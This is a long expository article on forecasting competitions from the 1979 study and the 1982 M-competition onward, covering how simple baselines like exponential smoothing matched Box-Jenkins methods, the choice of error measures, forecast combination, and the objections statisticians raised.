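# How research communities respond when simple baselines beat complex methods

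## What counts as a simple baseline, and what does it mean for one to win?

In predictive modelling, a baseline is an established method that a new method must beat to show that it adds something. A simple baseline can be explained in a sentence or two, such as the forecast that next month's sales will equal this month's. Researchers in forecasting, machine learning and AI safety have all tested simple baselines against the complex methods they were developing, on the same data, and found that the baseline predicted as well or better. Forecasting has the longest record of such results. Starting in 1982, Spyros Makridakis, then at the French business school INSEAD, organised a series of public forecasting contests called the M-competitions, and statisticians argued for many years over what the results meant.

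Forecasting researchers took decades to accept that simple methods can beat complex ones, and some still haven't. Yet anyone with the data can compute a simple forecast in minutes, and anyone who orders stock or plans a budget benefits from knowing that a simple method is good enough. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022), in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists*, wrote that they regularly came across papers at leading AI conferences and journals, some of them winners of best-paper awards, that measured new methods against plainly unsuitable benchmarks. Other papers offered plots of a handful of series as proof and tried no simple benchmark. Part of the trouble is that people disagree about what a fair comparison is, so this section defines the terms first.

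### Fitting, tuning and testing

The score that matters is out-of-sample accuracy, meaning accuracy on data that nobody used to build or choose the model. With a time series, the researcher usually sets aside the most recent values, fits the model to the earlier ones, and compares its forecasts with the values set aside. A close fit to the earlier values is a poor guide to forecast accuracy, because a flexible enough model can reproduce any past data, including its random variation. Statisticians call this overfitting. Makridakis, Hyndman and Petropoulos (2020) argue in *Forecasting in social settings* that two mistaken assumptions lay behind the early enthusiasm for sophisticated methods, namely that the best fit gives the best forecast and that past patterns would continue unchanged. Simple methods, they argue, capture the main features of a series, overfit less, and lose less accuracy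 when the pattern changes.

Most methods also have settings that researchers must choose, such as how much past data to use. Tuning means trying several settings and keeping those that score best on validation data, which is kept separate from both the fitting data and the final test data. If a researcher tries twenty settings on the test data and publishes the best score, that score is partly due to luck.

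*WhatIf-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for time-series forecasting, first ran its regression baselines with default settings, then found that minimal tuning raised their skill scores by 7 to 9 points. The tuned variants had been chosen using the test data, so *WhatIf-Bench* did not treat them as valid baselines and kept the default versions in its main comparison. Still, the gain suggests that a new method that beats an untuned baseline by five points may have no lead over a tuned one. The tuned baselines caught up with some of the modern pretrained models but stayed well below the best.

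### From the naive forecast to the Box-Jenkins method

The naive forecast sets the next value equal to the last one. A variant called Naive 2 does the same after adjusting for the seasons. Some series are random walks, in which each value equals the one before plus an unpredictable shock that averages zero, and no method can beat the naive forecast on them except by chance. Stock prices and wind speeds come close to this, as Hewamalage and colleagues point out, so on such data a complex method's score means little without the naive score for comparison.

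Exponential smoothing is a little more elaborate. It keeps a running estimate of the series' current level and corrects it each time a new value arrives:

level = α × new value + (1 − α) × old level

The forecast for the next period is the current level. The setting α lies between 0 and 1, and a larger α makes the level respond faster to new values. With α = 1, the method is the naive forecast. Weisstein shows in *Exponential Smoothing* that the value from j steps before the latest gets the weight α(1 − α)^j. With α = 0.5, the latest value gets a weight of one half, the one before it a quarter, the next an eighth, and so on. Robert Brown developed the method in the 1950s to forecast demand for thousands of items in navy warehouses, when the arithmetic had to be simple enough for mechanical calculators.

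An ARIMA model (autoregressive integrated moving average) is a statistical model of how a series depends on its own past. The analyst first makes the series stationary, so that its average and the size of its fluctuations no longer drift, usually by replacing each value with its change from the previous one. The model then forecasts the changes:

forecast = constant + weighted sum of the last p values + weighted sum of the last q forecast errors

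Adding the changes back up returns the forecast to the original scale. Three small whole numbers, p, d and q, describe the model, where d is the number of times the analyst took differences. George Box and Gwilym Jenkins popularised these models in a 1970 textbook that is the classic on the subject, according to OTexts' *Further reading*.

Their procedure, the Box-Jenkins method, leaves the choice of p, d and q to the analyst's judgement. A passage from the textbook, which appears online as O'Reilly's *Stochastic Model Building*, describes a cycle of identification (using the data to suggest a small class of candidate models), estimation of the parameters, and diagnostic checking to find and repair faults in the fitted model. Robert Nau explains the steps in Duke University's *Notes on nonseasonal ARIMA models*. The analyst plots the autocorrelations, the correlations between the series and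 itself one step earlier, two steps earlier and so on, and the partial autocorrelations, which remove whatever the shorter gaps already explain. If the partial autocorrelations stop abruptly after two steps while the autocorrelations fade gradually, the analyst sets p to 2 and q to 0. After fitting the model, the analyst draws the same plots for its errors. If there is a spike at one of the first few gaps, the analyst adds a term and starts again.

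Makridakis, Andersen and colleagues (1982) reported in *The Accuracy of Extrapolation (Time Series) Methods* that the Box-Jenkins entries in the first M-competition took more than an hour per series on average. Bayesian forecasting needed about five minutes of a person's attention, and every other method needed none.

Nau also lists familiar methods that are special cases of ARIMA(p,d,q). The naive forecast is ARIMA(0,1,0), and simple exponential smoothing is ARIMA(0,1,1). An analyst following Box and Jenkins on a series without seasons can therefore choose simple exponential smoothing if the data support it. When smoothing beats the model the analyst chose instead, the ARIMA family already included the better method, so the loss came from choosing the wrong model or estimating its weights badly.

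### A worked example

Suppose a series reads 100, 110, 104, and the next value, unknown to the forecaster, is 103. The naive forecast repeats the last value, 104. Exponential smoothing with α = 0.5 and a starting level of 100 has a level of 100 after the first value, 105 after the second and 104.5 after the third, so it forecasts 104.5. The straight line that best fits the three points rises by 2 a step and forecasts 108.7. A parabola fits all three points exactly but forecasts 82.

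| Method | Average miss on the second and third values | Forecast for the fourth | Miss on the fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive forecast | 8 | 104 | 1 |
| Exponential smoothing | 5.5 | 104.5 | 1.5 |
| Straight line | 4 | 108.7 | 5.7 |
| Parabola | 0 | 82 | 21 |

The better a method matched the past, the worse its forecast was. This is a small example of overfitting, but we can't draw general conclusions about the four methods from it. If the next value had been 110, the line would have missed by 1.3, smoothing by 5.5 and the naive forecast by 6. Anyone reporting only that result would have recommended the line.

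It takes many forecasts to tell skill from luck. *Evaluating Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong, 2001) lists a large sample of forecast errors among the standard requirements, along with a test against reasonable alternatives. The errors can come from many series, or from one series forecast repeatedly as the starting point moves forward a step at a time. *Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (2026), a comparison on sales data from an online marketplace, shows how much the number of series matters. With one series, statistical tests on 19 methods found none significantly better and ten worse. With 1,887 series, tests on 25 methods found 19 better.

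A chart is no substitute for measuring the error. If a forecaster repeats the naive forecast at every step and plots the results, the curve is a copy of the real series shifted one step to the right. It looks accurate because readers notice the small horizontal gap between the curves and overlook the vertical gap, which is the error.

A simple baseline wins when both methods are tuned with equal care and the baseline's average out-of-sample error over many forecasts is no higher than the complex method's. A tie counts as a win for the baseline because the complex method requires more resources without a demonstrated benefit. The result applies only to the kind of data and the methods tested. In *Foundation or Formula?* (2026), a study on simulated series, Google's pretrained forecasting model TimesFM-3 won all 29 statistically significant comparisons with a benchmark that averages three kinds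 of exponential smoothing. The benchmark did especially badly on one group of series whose seasonal pattern changed over time, because it corrects for seasons with fixed factors.

### Measuring the error

To average over many series, researchers need a measure that does not depend on units, or a series in millions of dollars would drown one in percentages. Four such measures recur in the literature:

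- MAPE (mean absolute percentage error) = the average of 100 × |actual − forecast| ÷ |actual|
- sMAPE (symmetric MAPE) = the average of 200 × |actual − forecast| ÷ (|actual| + |forecast|)
- MASE (mean absolute scaled error) = the average of |actual − forecast| ÷ scaling error, where the scaling error is the naive forecast's average miss over the past values
- Average rank = a method's place on each series (1 for the smallest error), averaged over all series

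In the example, the naive forecast missed by 10 and then by 6 within the known data, so the scaling error is their average, 8. The naive forecast missed the fourth value by 1, so its MASE is 1 ÷ 8 = 0.125. Smoothing scores 0.19, the line 0.71 and the parabola 2.6. The line scores below 1 and still loses to the naive forecast, because a MASE of 1 represents the naive method's average miss on the known data, and the fourth value moved less than usual. It is therefore safer to compare the methods' scores with each other than with 1.

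The choice of error measure matters. MAPE divides by the actual value, so it becomes very large when that value is near zero and is undefined when it is zero. The organisers of the 1982 contest left out a few series whose MAPE exceeded 1000 percent. MAPE also penalises high forecasts more than low ones. A forecast of 150 against an actual value of 100 scores 50 percent, while a forecast of 100 against an actual value of 150 scores 33 percent. Under sMAPE both score 40 percent, but sMAPE penalises low forecasts more than high ones. Against an actual value of 100, a forecast of 50 scores 67 percent and a forecast of 150 scores 40 percent.

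Hyndman and Koehler (2006), in *Another look at measures of forecast accuracy*, recommended against every measure used in the first and third M-competitions and proposed MASE instead. They objected to ranks because a rank depends on how many methods take part and hides the size of the errors. In the example, smoothing trails the naive forecast by half a unit and the parabola trails the line by more than fifteen, but ranking counts each gap as one place.

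Makridakis and colleagues, including Hyndman, wrote in 2020 that forecasters still had not agreed on a best measure. In their table, exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data performs well against other single methods by MAPE and sMAPE but does poorly by MASE.

### What "simple" means

People who agree on the error measure may still disagree about which method is simpler. If simplicity means having few parameters, ARIMA(0,1,1) and simple exponential smoothing are equally simple, since each has one weight to estimate. Box and Jenkins themselves wanted models that were "parsimonious" in this sense. Another definition is based on how much computing or expert time a method requires. By that definition, the Box-Jenkins method is complex because it takes an hour of an analyst's attention per series, even if the final equation is short.

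Green and Armstrong (2015), in *Simple versus complex forecasting*, call a forecasting procedure simple if the people who rely on the forecast can explain the method, how the model represents prior knowledge, how its parts relate, and how the forecast bears on their decision. This definition does not depend on the number of variables or the effort of building the model. Armstrong had once interviewed analysts at a large firm that had bought an expensive model of its market share, with training courses included, and none of them could explain how it worked.

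How a review defines complexity affects which studies it counts as evidence. When Green and Armstrong asked forecasters for studies that contradicted their conclusion in favour of simple methods, most of the replies equated complexity with the number of variables, so the studies fell outside the review. Some researchers also think that breaking a problem into parts and forecasting each part makes a method more complex, while Green and Armstrong count it as a way of simplifying. A reader who measures complexity by the number of parameters or steps could accept every number in their review and still reject its main conclusion.

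A method is complex only relative to a baseline with fewer parameters, modelling steps or expert choices, so the same method can be complex in one comparison and simple in another. The Box-Jenkins method once took an hour of an analyst's time. After programmers wrote good algorithms to choose p, d and q, it no longer did, and it became competitive with exponential smoothing and sometimes better. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of forecasting with large language models, now lists Box-Jenkins ARIMA models as strong, low-cost baselines. It also recommends pretrained forecasting models such as Chronos as baselines, because they are far smaller than a leading language model. Chronos may be a sensible baseline in that comparison, but one version has 120 million parameters and few of its users could explain it.

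### How to tell that a field has absorbed a result

A field has absorbed a result when later work uses it, since researchers can accept a finding in conversation without changing how they work. Three signs show that this has happened. Citation is the weakest, because authors also cite papers out of habit or to dismiss them. Inclusion in later comparisons is stronger, because it means researchers who propose new methods also test the simple baseline and report its score, even when it makes their own method look bad. The strongest sign is a change in defaults or theory, as when forecasting software offers the method as standard, or when theorists work out why it succeeds and teach the explanation.

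A measure can be widely cited and used in a major competition while some researchers keep using unsuitable alternatives, as has happened with MASE. The publisher's page lists 3,551 works that cite Hyndman and Koehler's paper, and the organisers of the fourth M-competition included MASE in their scoring, averaged with sMAPE. Yet in 2022 Hewamalage and colleagues still found papers that used MAPE on series with values between −1 and 1, where dividing by near-zero numbers makes the result meaningless.

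Theory can also lag far behind practice. Exponential smoothing has been used since the 1950s and became the most popular forecasting method in business. A full statistical model for it, with prediction intervals and a procedure for choosing among its variants, came decades later. *Forecasting with Exponential Smoothing* (Hyndman, Koehler and colleagues, 2008) dates the two key papers to 1997 and 2002.

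## What did the first forecasting competitions find?

### Comparisons before the competitions

Researchers had used exponential smoothing for years before they began to compare it systematically with more elaborate methods. Armstrong (1984), in *Forecasting by Extrapolation*, found 39 published studies that compared sophisticated and simple ways of extrapolating a series. None were from before 1960, and 25 were from the 1970s. D. J. Reid compared prediction techniques on economic data in a 1969 doctoral thesis at the University of Nottingham.

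The best-known early comparison came from Paul Newbold and Clive Granger in 1974. They compared the Box-Jenkins method on 106 macroeconomic and sales series with two automatic methods, which Simmons describes in a thesis on automating Box-Jenkins. One was Holt-Winters, an extension of exponential smoothing that keeps running estimates of the level, trend and seasonal pattern. The other was stepwise autoregression, which forecasts from a weighted sum of only the past values that help. The automatic methods did fairly well, but Box-Jenkins did best, which agreed with what most academics then believed.

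### Measuring the cost of a simple method

Makridakis came to forecasting by accident. His doctorate was in management information systems, and he and Steven Wheelwright taught the forecasting course at INSEAD because no professor wanted to. He told Fildes and Nikolopoulos (2006), in the interview *Spyros Makridakis*, that an executive who had taken the course hired him as a consultant. The executive forecast by decomposition, which splits a series into a trend, a seasonal pattern and a remainder. When Makridakis asked why he didn't use the Box-Jenkins method, the executive said he could not explain it to his boss.

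Makridakis assumed that Box-Jenkins was more accurate than simpler methods. He wanted to measure the difference so that managers could weigh it against the advantage of using a method they understood. He first tested the methods on simulated series, and simple exponential smoothing beat Box-Jenkins. He decided not to publish this result because he expected critics to say that he had generated series that happened to suit smoothing.

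Makridakis then collected 111 real series, many through his consulting contacts, and analysed them with his research assistant, Michèle Hibon. They started with the naive forecast and worked up to more complex methods, but accuracy did not improve. He recalled that they spent a very long time checking the results because he did not believe that Box-Jenkins could do worse than Naive 2. Computing was so slow that they ran programs over the weekend to have results on Monday. They became more confident when they found lesser-known studies that agreed with theirs, such as a 1975 comparison on tourist numbers in Hawaii. Makridakis told this story almost thirty years later, so he may have simplified the events.

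Makridakis and Hibon published their results in *Accuracy of Forecasting* (1979) after a leading American journal had rejected them. They compared Box-Jenkins with 21 other methods, including moving averages, several kinds of exponential smoothing and straight trend lines. They ran most of the simple methods twice, once on the raw data and once on seasonally adjusted data. Their accuracy measures included MAPE, the average absolute percentage error, and "percentage better", the share of forecasts on which one method came closer to the actual value than another. They also used regression to predict a method's accuracy from the characteristics of a series, and tried to explain why three major earlier studies had reached conflicting conclusions.

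The main finding was that single exponential smoothing, which tracks only a level, had a lower MAPE than Box-Jenkins when applied to seasonally adjusted data, both overall and at most forecast horizons (the number of periods ahead). Naive 2 also beat Box-Jenkins, by a smaller margin. *ARMA Models and the Box–Jenkins Methodology* (Makridakis and Hibon, 1997) still called such results surprising, since single smoothing is an ARIMA model.

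### How the 1982 competition worked

One person had run every method in the 1979 study, and statisticians suggested that the analyst was at fault. Makridakis responded by inviting experts to run their own methods in the first M-competition. Seven took part, using 24 methods. The *M1 competition* page of the MOFC, a forecasting centre in Cyprus that continues Makridakis's work, lists these as 15 methods and nine variations.

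The simple end of the range included the naive forecast, moving averages, trend lines and exponential smoothing. Eight of these simple methods again appeared twice, with and without seasonal adjustment. The complex end included Box-Jenkins and three methods that need some explanation:

- Lewandowski's FORSYS: a form of smoothing whose weights change with the stability and randomness of the series.
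- Parzen's ARARMA: one autoregression removes the long-lasting patterns, and a second model describes what is left.
- Bayesian forecasting: the program assumes that in each period the series may carry on as before, jump to a new level, change its slope or have a one-off disturbance. It updates the probability of each as data arrive.

Makridakis and colleagues collected 1001 series, of which 617 were monthly, 203 quarterly and 181 yearly. The series came from single firms ("micro" data), whole industries, national economies ("macro" data) and population statistics. The organisers filled quotas for each type instead of drawing a random sample, so the results don't automatically apply to all series. They held back the last 18 values of each monthly series, 8 of each quarterly series and 6 of each yearly series, and asked for forecasts of them.

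Box-Jenkins took more than an hour per series, so the full set would have taken over a thousand hours. The organisers therefore let some participants forecast a subsample of 111, taking every ninth series starting from the fourth. Box-Jenkins, Lewandowski and Parzen have scores only for these 111, which are not the same series as in the 1979 study. Anyone could write to the organisers for a computer tape with the data, the forecasts and the evaluation programs.

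They scored the forecasts in five ways: MAPE, mean squared error, average rank, the median percentage error and percentage better.

### How the methods ranked

Across all the data, Makridakis and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the average ranks of the leading methods and that of single exponential smoothing on seasonally adjusted data. On the 111 series, where 24 methods were ranked, the largest gap was only 0.31 of a place. A gap had to exceed 0.36 to be significant at the 1 percent level.

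The methods did differ on particular kinds of data. The table shows how many places above (positive) or below (negative) single smoothing each method ranked on the 111 series. An asterisk marks a significant difference. Holt's method is smoothing with a trend, and Holt-Winters also adds seasonality.

| Method | Yearly | Quarterly | Monthly | Micro | Macro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holt | 2.22* | 0.18 | 0.04 | −0.07 | 1.14* |
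| Holt-Winters | 2.22* | 0.19 | −0.04 | −0.42 | 1.01* |
| Box-Jenkins | 1.13 | 0.39 | −0.06 | −0.19 | 0.37 |
| Lewandowski | 1.62* | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.70* | 0.78* |
| Parzen | 1.57* | 0.88 | −0.04 | −0.03 | 0.82* |

Single smoothing did badly on yearly data because it forecasts a flat line and such data often have a strong trend. Holt's method fixes this problem and takes little more effort. Box-Jenkins did not differ significantly from single smoothing in any category, including the industry, demographic, seasonal and non-seasonal groups that the table leaves out. The hour an analyst spent on each series with Box-Jenkins therefore produced no measurable improvement in rank over single smoothing, which a computer could run unaided.

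The best method also depended on how far ahead the forecast was. The smoothing methods did well at one or two periods, Parzen's method did well along with them at three to six, and Lewandowski's did best from seven periods on. A company planning next month's production could therefore reasonably choose a different method from one planning next year's capacity.

Much of the variation in forecast errors came from the series rather than the methods, since some series were much harder to forecast than others. Makridakis and colleagues ran an analysis of variance, which compares the variation due to each factor with the unexplained variation. For the eight best methods on monthly data from the 111 series, the ratio was only 1.4 for the choice of method, against 4.8 for the horizon and 102 for the series. The test assumes that errors follow a normal distribution, which the organisers acknowledged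 was false, but the differences are so large that the order is probably right.

### Why the ranking depended on the measure

The order of Box-Jenkins and single smoothing depended on the measure. Makridakis and Hibon (1997) reported that smoothing had a lower MAPE than Box-Jenkins on the 111 series. Box-Jenkins had the better average rank, by about 0.09 of a place, if we weight the yearly, quarterly and monthly results by the number of forecasts in each. That lead is far too small to mean anything, but it is enough to reverse the order of the two methods. The two measures can disagree because ranks ignore the size of the errors.

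Mean squared error was the least reliable of the five accuracy measures. An adaptive method called Automatic AEP had one of the best mean squared errors on all 1001 series and one of the worst on the subset of 111. Its scores on the other four measures were much steadier. The organisers also scored Holt-Winters on nine subsamples. Mean squared error varied more than MAPE from one subsample to the next, and the two measures based on comparisons between methods varied least.

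### Why complexity didn't help

Makridakis and colleagues thought that the randomness of the data was the main reason simple methods did well against complex ones. A noisy series has little extra pattern for a complex method to find, and single-firm and monthly data are noisier than national yearly data. They also suspected that some sophisticated methods extended trends too far into the future. They proposed both explanations after seeing the results, and called the first a hypothesis.

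Other refinements did not improve accuracy either. Seasonal adjustment by a simple moving-average method gave forecasts as good as those from CENSUS II, a much more elaborate program. Smoothing methods that updated their weights as data arrived did no better than those with fixed weights. Preliminary work found no evidence that longer data histories improved the methods' relative accuracy.

In their 1997 paper, Makridakis and Hibon tested the suspicion about trends by running an automatic Box-Jenkins program on all 1001 series and changing one step at a time. The original method removes a trend by differencing and then carries the trend forward. They tried four ways of damping the trend, so that it flattened further into the forecast, and all four forecast better than differencing. With the trend handled differently, the rest of the Box-Jenkins method was slightly more accurate than comparable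 simple methods. The 1982 result therefore seems to reflect a fault in one step of a particular method more than a general weakness of complex models.

### Averaging several forecasts

The competition's most useful result for practitioners was probably about forecast combination, which means averaging the forecasts of several methods. If the true value is 100 and two methods forecast 106 and 96, their average of 101 misses by 1, while the methods miss by 6 and 4. If they forecast 106 and 104 instead, the average misses by 5, halfway between their errors of 6 and 4. The average forecast's absolute error is never larger than the methods' average absolute error, and it is smaller whenever some methods forecast too high and others too low.

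J. M. Bates and Granger had proposed combining forecasts in 1969, with more weight on the method that had done better recently. In one of their schemes, each method's weight is

weight = (1 ÷ S) ÷ (sum of 1 ÷ S over all the methods)

where S is the method's sum of squared errors over a recent stretch, such as the last 12 months. If one method has S = 100 and another has S = 300, their weights are 0.75 and 0.25. Newbold and Granger tried five such schemes on 80 monthly series in 1974, and this type did better than schemes that also estimated how the methods' errors moved together. They found that combining the best forecast with another one usually improved it, and that a combination of the two automatic methods did well against Box-Jenkins.

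Armstrong collected other estimates of the gain. Combining two methods reduced the error by 12 percent for Bates and Granger's air-travel data and by 17 percent for an international photographic market. Some other estimates were as high as 80 or 90 percent. But the samples were small, and the reductions are relative to the average error of the individual methods. A combination will almost always have a smaller error than that average, for the reason given above. Beating the best individual method is harder, and it matters because the forecaster could otherwise have used that method alone.

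In the 1982 competition, a plain average of six methods forecast better overall than any of the six. Five were smoothing methods and the other was Automatic AEP, so a computer could produce the average without an analyst. Makridakis and colleagues also tried a weighted average of the same methods, with weights based on the size of each method's past errors and how those errors were correlated across methods. It did well, but not as well as the plain average.

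The weighted average may have been less accurate because, unlike the plain average, it required estimating weights. With six methods, the program had to estimate 21 variances and covariances separately for each series, and some series were short. The five smoothing methods also tend to make similar errors, so the data contain little information about which of them should get more weight.

Makridakis and Robert Winkler followed this up in 1983 by averaging more methods on the same 1001 series. Each added method helped less than the one before, but according to Armstrong the fourth and fifth still brought substantial gains. The main benefit of averaging is that forecasters, who usually don't know which method will do best, no longer have to choose one. Clemen's *Combining forecasts* (1989) listed more than 200 items on the subject in its bibliography.

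### The four conclusions

The 1982 paper contained little interpretation. Armstrong (2005), in *Commentary on the Makridakis Time Series Competition (M-Competition)*, attributes this partly to a wish to stay unbiased but mostly to the difficulty of getting the authors to agree, since many had a stake in particular methods. The conclusions that people usually cite come from a later paper, and MOFC lists them:

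1. Statistically sophisticated or complex methods do not necessarily forecast more accurately than simpler ones.
2. The ranking of the methods changes with the measure of accuracy.
3. A combination of methods is, on average, more accurate than the individual methods in it, and does very well against other methods.
4. The accuracy of a method depends on how far ahead it forecasts.

The word "necessarily" limits the first conclusion. The competition refuted the belief that a method can be trusted to forecast better because it is more sophisticated, but it did not establish that simple methods are better.

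### Where "simple always wins" goes too far

Sophisticated methods sometimes beat simple ones in Makridakis's competition. Lewandowski's method ranked significantly better than single smoothing on yearly, macro, micro and non-seasonal data. Holt's method, which is simple, outranked Lewandowski's on yearly and macro data, but Lewandowski's was ahead on micro and non-seasonal data and did best at long horizons. The popular version of the result, that simple methods always win, is therefore too strong. Makridakis came close to it in the 2004 interview, when he said that simpler methods had done as well as or better than sophisticated ones whatever the data.

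A forecaster also has to know which simple method to choose. Despite the overall tie, single smoothing on yearly data ranked more than two places behind Holt's method on average. Makridakis and colleagues advised users to choose a method according to the type of data and the horizon. Armstrong was sceptical of such advice because nobody had written down before the competition which methods would suit which data. With so many methods and categories, some methods will come out ahead by luck.

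The overall tie also depends on the mix of series. The 617 monthly series were 62 percent of the series but, with 18 forecasts each, supplied 80 percent of the forecasts. On the full set, Holt-Winters ranked 1.04 places better than single smoothing on yearly data and 0.26 better on quarterly data, but 0.11 worse on monthly data, so its overall lead was only 0.02. If the organisers had collected mostly yearly series, they would have reported a clear win for methods that model a trend.

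Armstrong found a similar pattern in the wider literature when he reviewed 39 studies. In 21 of them, the differences between sophisticated and simple methods were negligible. Of the other 18, eleven favoured sophisticated methods and seven favoured simple ones. Armstrong then discounted three of the eleven because later work had challenged them, and three more because the "sophisticated" winner was exponential smoothing, which was available before 1960. That left five studies favouring sophisticated methods and seven favouring simple ones, based on his own subjective ratings of sophistication. He concluded that simple methods were adequate for business use because they were about as accurate, cheaper and easier to understand.

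All of these studies forecast each series from its own past values alone, and the series were mostly business or economic. *Why didn't Box-Jenkins win (again)*, another analysis of the competition's 111 series, found that many were very short, had obvious structural breaks or contained little information in their histories. If such series are typical, no method that uses only past values will forecast them reliably, and a tie between simple and complex methods partly reflects how little there was to predict.

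## What did statisticians object, and which objections held up?

Statisticians began to object before the 1979 study was in print. In 2004, Makridakis told Fildes and Nikolopoulos that he had first sent it to the *Journal of the American Statistical Association*. As he remembered it, the editor and reviewers replied that they did not publish papers like this and that the results "do not make any sense". He said that they named no fault in the method and rejected the paper because it contradicted their theory. The editors might have told the story differently, but Makridakis had described similar reactions in 1983. He wrote then that acquaintances who had read the working paper asked whether he really wanted to publish it, and that people had told him the M-competition would "kill the field of forecasting".

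Most of the objections are on record because two journals printed them. The Royal Statistical Society published the 1974 paper by Newbold and Granger and the 1979 paper by Makridakis and Hibon together with comments from other statisticians. Hyndman quotes from both discussions in *A brief history of time series forecasting competitions*. He disagrees with most of the speakers, so he may not have chosen their strongest arguments. In 1983 the *Journal of Forecasting* published seven commentaries on the 1982 competition, which Armstrong and Edward Lusk had requested from outside experts. It also published replies from seven of the nine people who wrote the 1982 paper.

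### The analyst lacked skill

Chris Chatfield said in 1979 that he found it hard to believe that the Box-Jenkins method, properly applied, could do worse than so many simple methods. He suspected that studies disagreed mainly because analysts differed in skill, and said of Makridakis and Hibon that "these authors are more at home with simple procedures than with Box-Jenkins". Many ARIMA models use past forecast errors, which don't exist at the start of a series. W. G. Gilchrist wondered whether Makridakis and Hibon had failed to estimate them by running the model backwards.

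Makridakis later recalled Maurice Priestley and James Durbin, whom he regarded as close to gods, telling him that he was not a good statistician. But in the passages Hyndman quotes, Chatfield makes this charge.

Allan Andersen of the University of Sydney produced the Box-Jenkins forecasts for the 1982 competition. He wrote afterwards that the need for human analysis put the analyst in a "no-win" situation, and described his procedure so that others could judge it. He computed the autocorrelations, chose a tentative model and plotted the data. If the series seemed to grow exponentially, he tried again with logarithms. He then checked the model's errors, and when two models passed, he compared their simplicity and fit. None of the seven commentators attacked his competence.

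Robert Carbone, Andersen and two colleagues tested the objection in 1983. They compared technical experts with people who had limited training, individual analysis of each series with automatic runs, and forecasts with and without adjustments by judgement. Neither expertise nor individual analysis nor adjustment improved accuracy. According to Armstrong, students with a modest amount of instruction did as well as experts. Carbone and Andersen had both entered the 1982 competition, so they had a stake in the answer. But several other researchers, most of them from outside the competition, tested programs that choose an ARIMA model automatically. Makridakis and Hibon reported in 1997 that these programs forecast about as well as Andersen, or better. If a program with no judgement can match an expert, the expert's skill cannot have made much difference on these series. It could still matter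 on longer series, where an analyst has more data to work with.

Makridakis noticed that critics had blamed the analyst before. They accused Chatfield and D. L. Prothero of using the Box-Jenkins method improperly in a case study published in 1973, and after a 1978 contest on four series, critics again blamed whoever had run the method. Michael Geurts, one of the 1983 commentators, thought that two experienced analysts would probably choose different models from the same plots. A critic can therefore always say that the analyst missed the right model, so no result could count against the method. And if Chatfield could not apply it to his critics' satisfaction, an ordinary company forecaster has little chance of doing so.

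Box-Jenkins had once been the simpler method in a similar dispute. In the early 1970s, several studies found that its ARIMA models forecast at least as accurately as econometric models, which are large systems of equations linking many economic variables. These studies helped make Box-Jenkins popular. Makridakis wrote that econometricians had defended their models in much the same way as statisticians were now defending Box-Jenkins.

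### The true model must forecast best

Priestley said in 1979 that a method's performance on a series depends on the model the series follows, the forecaster's ability to identify and fit that model, and the measure of accuracy. Makridakis and Hibon replied that "empirical evidence is in disagreement with his theoretical arguments". This was a little unfair, because Priestley had mentioned the difficult part, which is fitting the model.

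A forecaster who knew exactly how a series was generated, including every parameter, could make the forecast with the lowest possible expected squared error. Real forecasters have to estimate the parameters from limited data, so a wrong model with fewer parameters can forecast better than the right one.

Suppose each value equals a fixed level, plus 0.5 for every period that has passed, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 10. We have eight values and want to forecast the ninth. We could fit a straight line, which is exactly the right model, or ignore the trend and forecast the average of the eight values. The expected squared errors are

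average: 100 + 100 ÷ 8 + (4.5 × 0.5)² ≈ 118

fitted line: 100 + 100 ÷ 8 + 4.5² × (100 ÷ 42) ≈ 161

The 100 is the variance of the noise in the ninth period, which nobody can forecast. The 100 ÷ 8 is the expected squared error from estimating the level with eight noisy values. The ninth period comes 4.5 periods after the middle of the data, so the average misses 4.5 periods of trend, which adds about 5 to its expected squared error. The line includes the trend but multiplies any error in its estimated slope by 4.5, which adds about 48. (The variance of the estimated slope is 100 ÷ 42, where 42 is the sum of the squared distances of the eight periods from their middle.) The trend is real, but eight values are too few to estimate it accurately enough to improve the forecast.

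The average beats the fitted line when the true slope is below about 1.5, the standard error of the estimated slope. The line does better with a steeper trend or more data. At a slope of 0.5, it needs 17 values to beat the average. The series in the 1982 competition had between 9 and 132 values, so some were short enough for this problem to arise.

Other researchers reached the same conclusion in other ways. Armstrong cites a result by Johannes Ledolter and Bovas Abraham that unnecessary parameters raise the mean squared forecast error by a fraction 1/n, where n is the number of past values. He also cites simulations by Derek Bunn in which errors grew when the model was too complex for the series or too simple, such as a model without a trend term for a series with a trend.

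The same reasoning applies to forecast combination. Newbold and Granger recommended it in 1974, and a discussant, G. J. A. Stern, called combined methods "non-starters". Priestley argued that combining could help only if the Box-Jenkins model was inadequate, since otherwise that model's forecast would already be the best possible. But if the slope in the example is 1.5, the average has an expected squared error of 158 and the line 161, while a forecast halfway between them has 136, even though the line is exactly the right model.

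Geurts made a similar assumption in 1983. He wrote that if equal weights were the best way to combine forecasts, weights estimated from the data should have come out equal. But estimated weights contain errors too, so they can come out unequal even when equal weights are best. Robert Winkler, who had handled the combinations in the 1982 competition, replied that he and Makridakis had since tried simpler weights based only on the size of each method's past errors. These did better than both the plain average and weights that also used the correlations between methods.

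Everette Gardner, a US Navy officer who managed information systems, had a more practical objection to combining forecasts. Running six methods was a lot of trouble, and the plain average did no better than some of them on median percentage error and mean squared error. Winkler replied that, compared with each method individually, the plain average had been closer to the actual value 53 to 70 percent of the time, depending on the method, and 59 percent on average. That advantage is modest, but the extra work matters less now that computers can run six methods in seconds.

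Newbold asked why exponential smoothing, itself an ARIMA model, should beat the model that the analyst chose. He had examined such cases in his 1974 study and found that outliers were often the cause. A few extreme values can distort the autocorrelations and lead the analyst to the wrong model. The diagnostic check should have caught the mistake, but in Newbold's study it rarely rejected a model, even though he and Granger had chosen many of the models on thin evidence. Newbold and his colleagues later studied how the check behaves on short series.

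### Averaging errors across unlike series

Gilchrist warned in 1979 that an average over many series could hide a method's strength on one type. The 1982 organisers responded by reporting results for each type of series. Geurts called this a substantial improvement but noted that the best method for a type may not be the best for a particular series of that type.

The critics had a stronger case against averaging mean squared errors across series. Newbold pointed out that multiplying some of the series by 1,000 would change how the methods compared. Suppose method A misses by 2 on one series and by 1 on another, while method B misses by 1 and then by 2. Each has a mean squared error of 2.5. Recording the second series in grams instead of kilograms changes A's misses to 2 and 1,000 and B's to 1 and 2,000. B's mean squared error is then about four times A's, although neither method's forecasts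 have changed.

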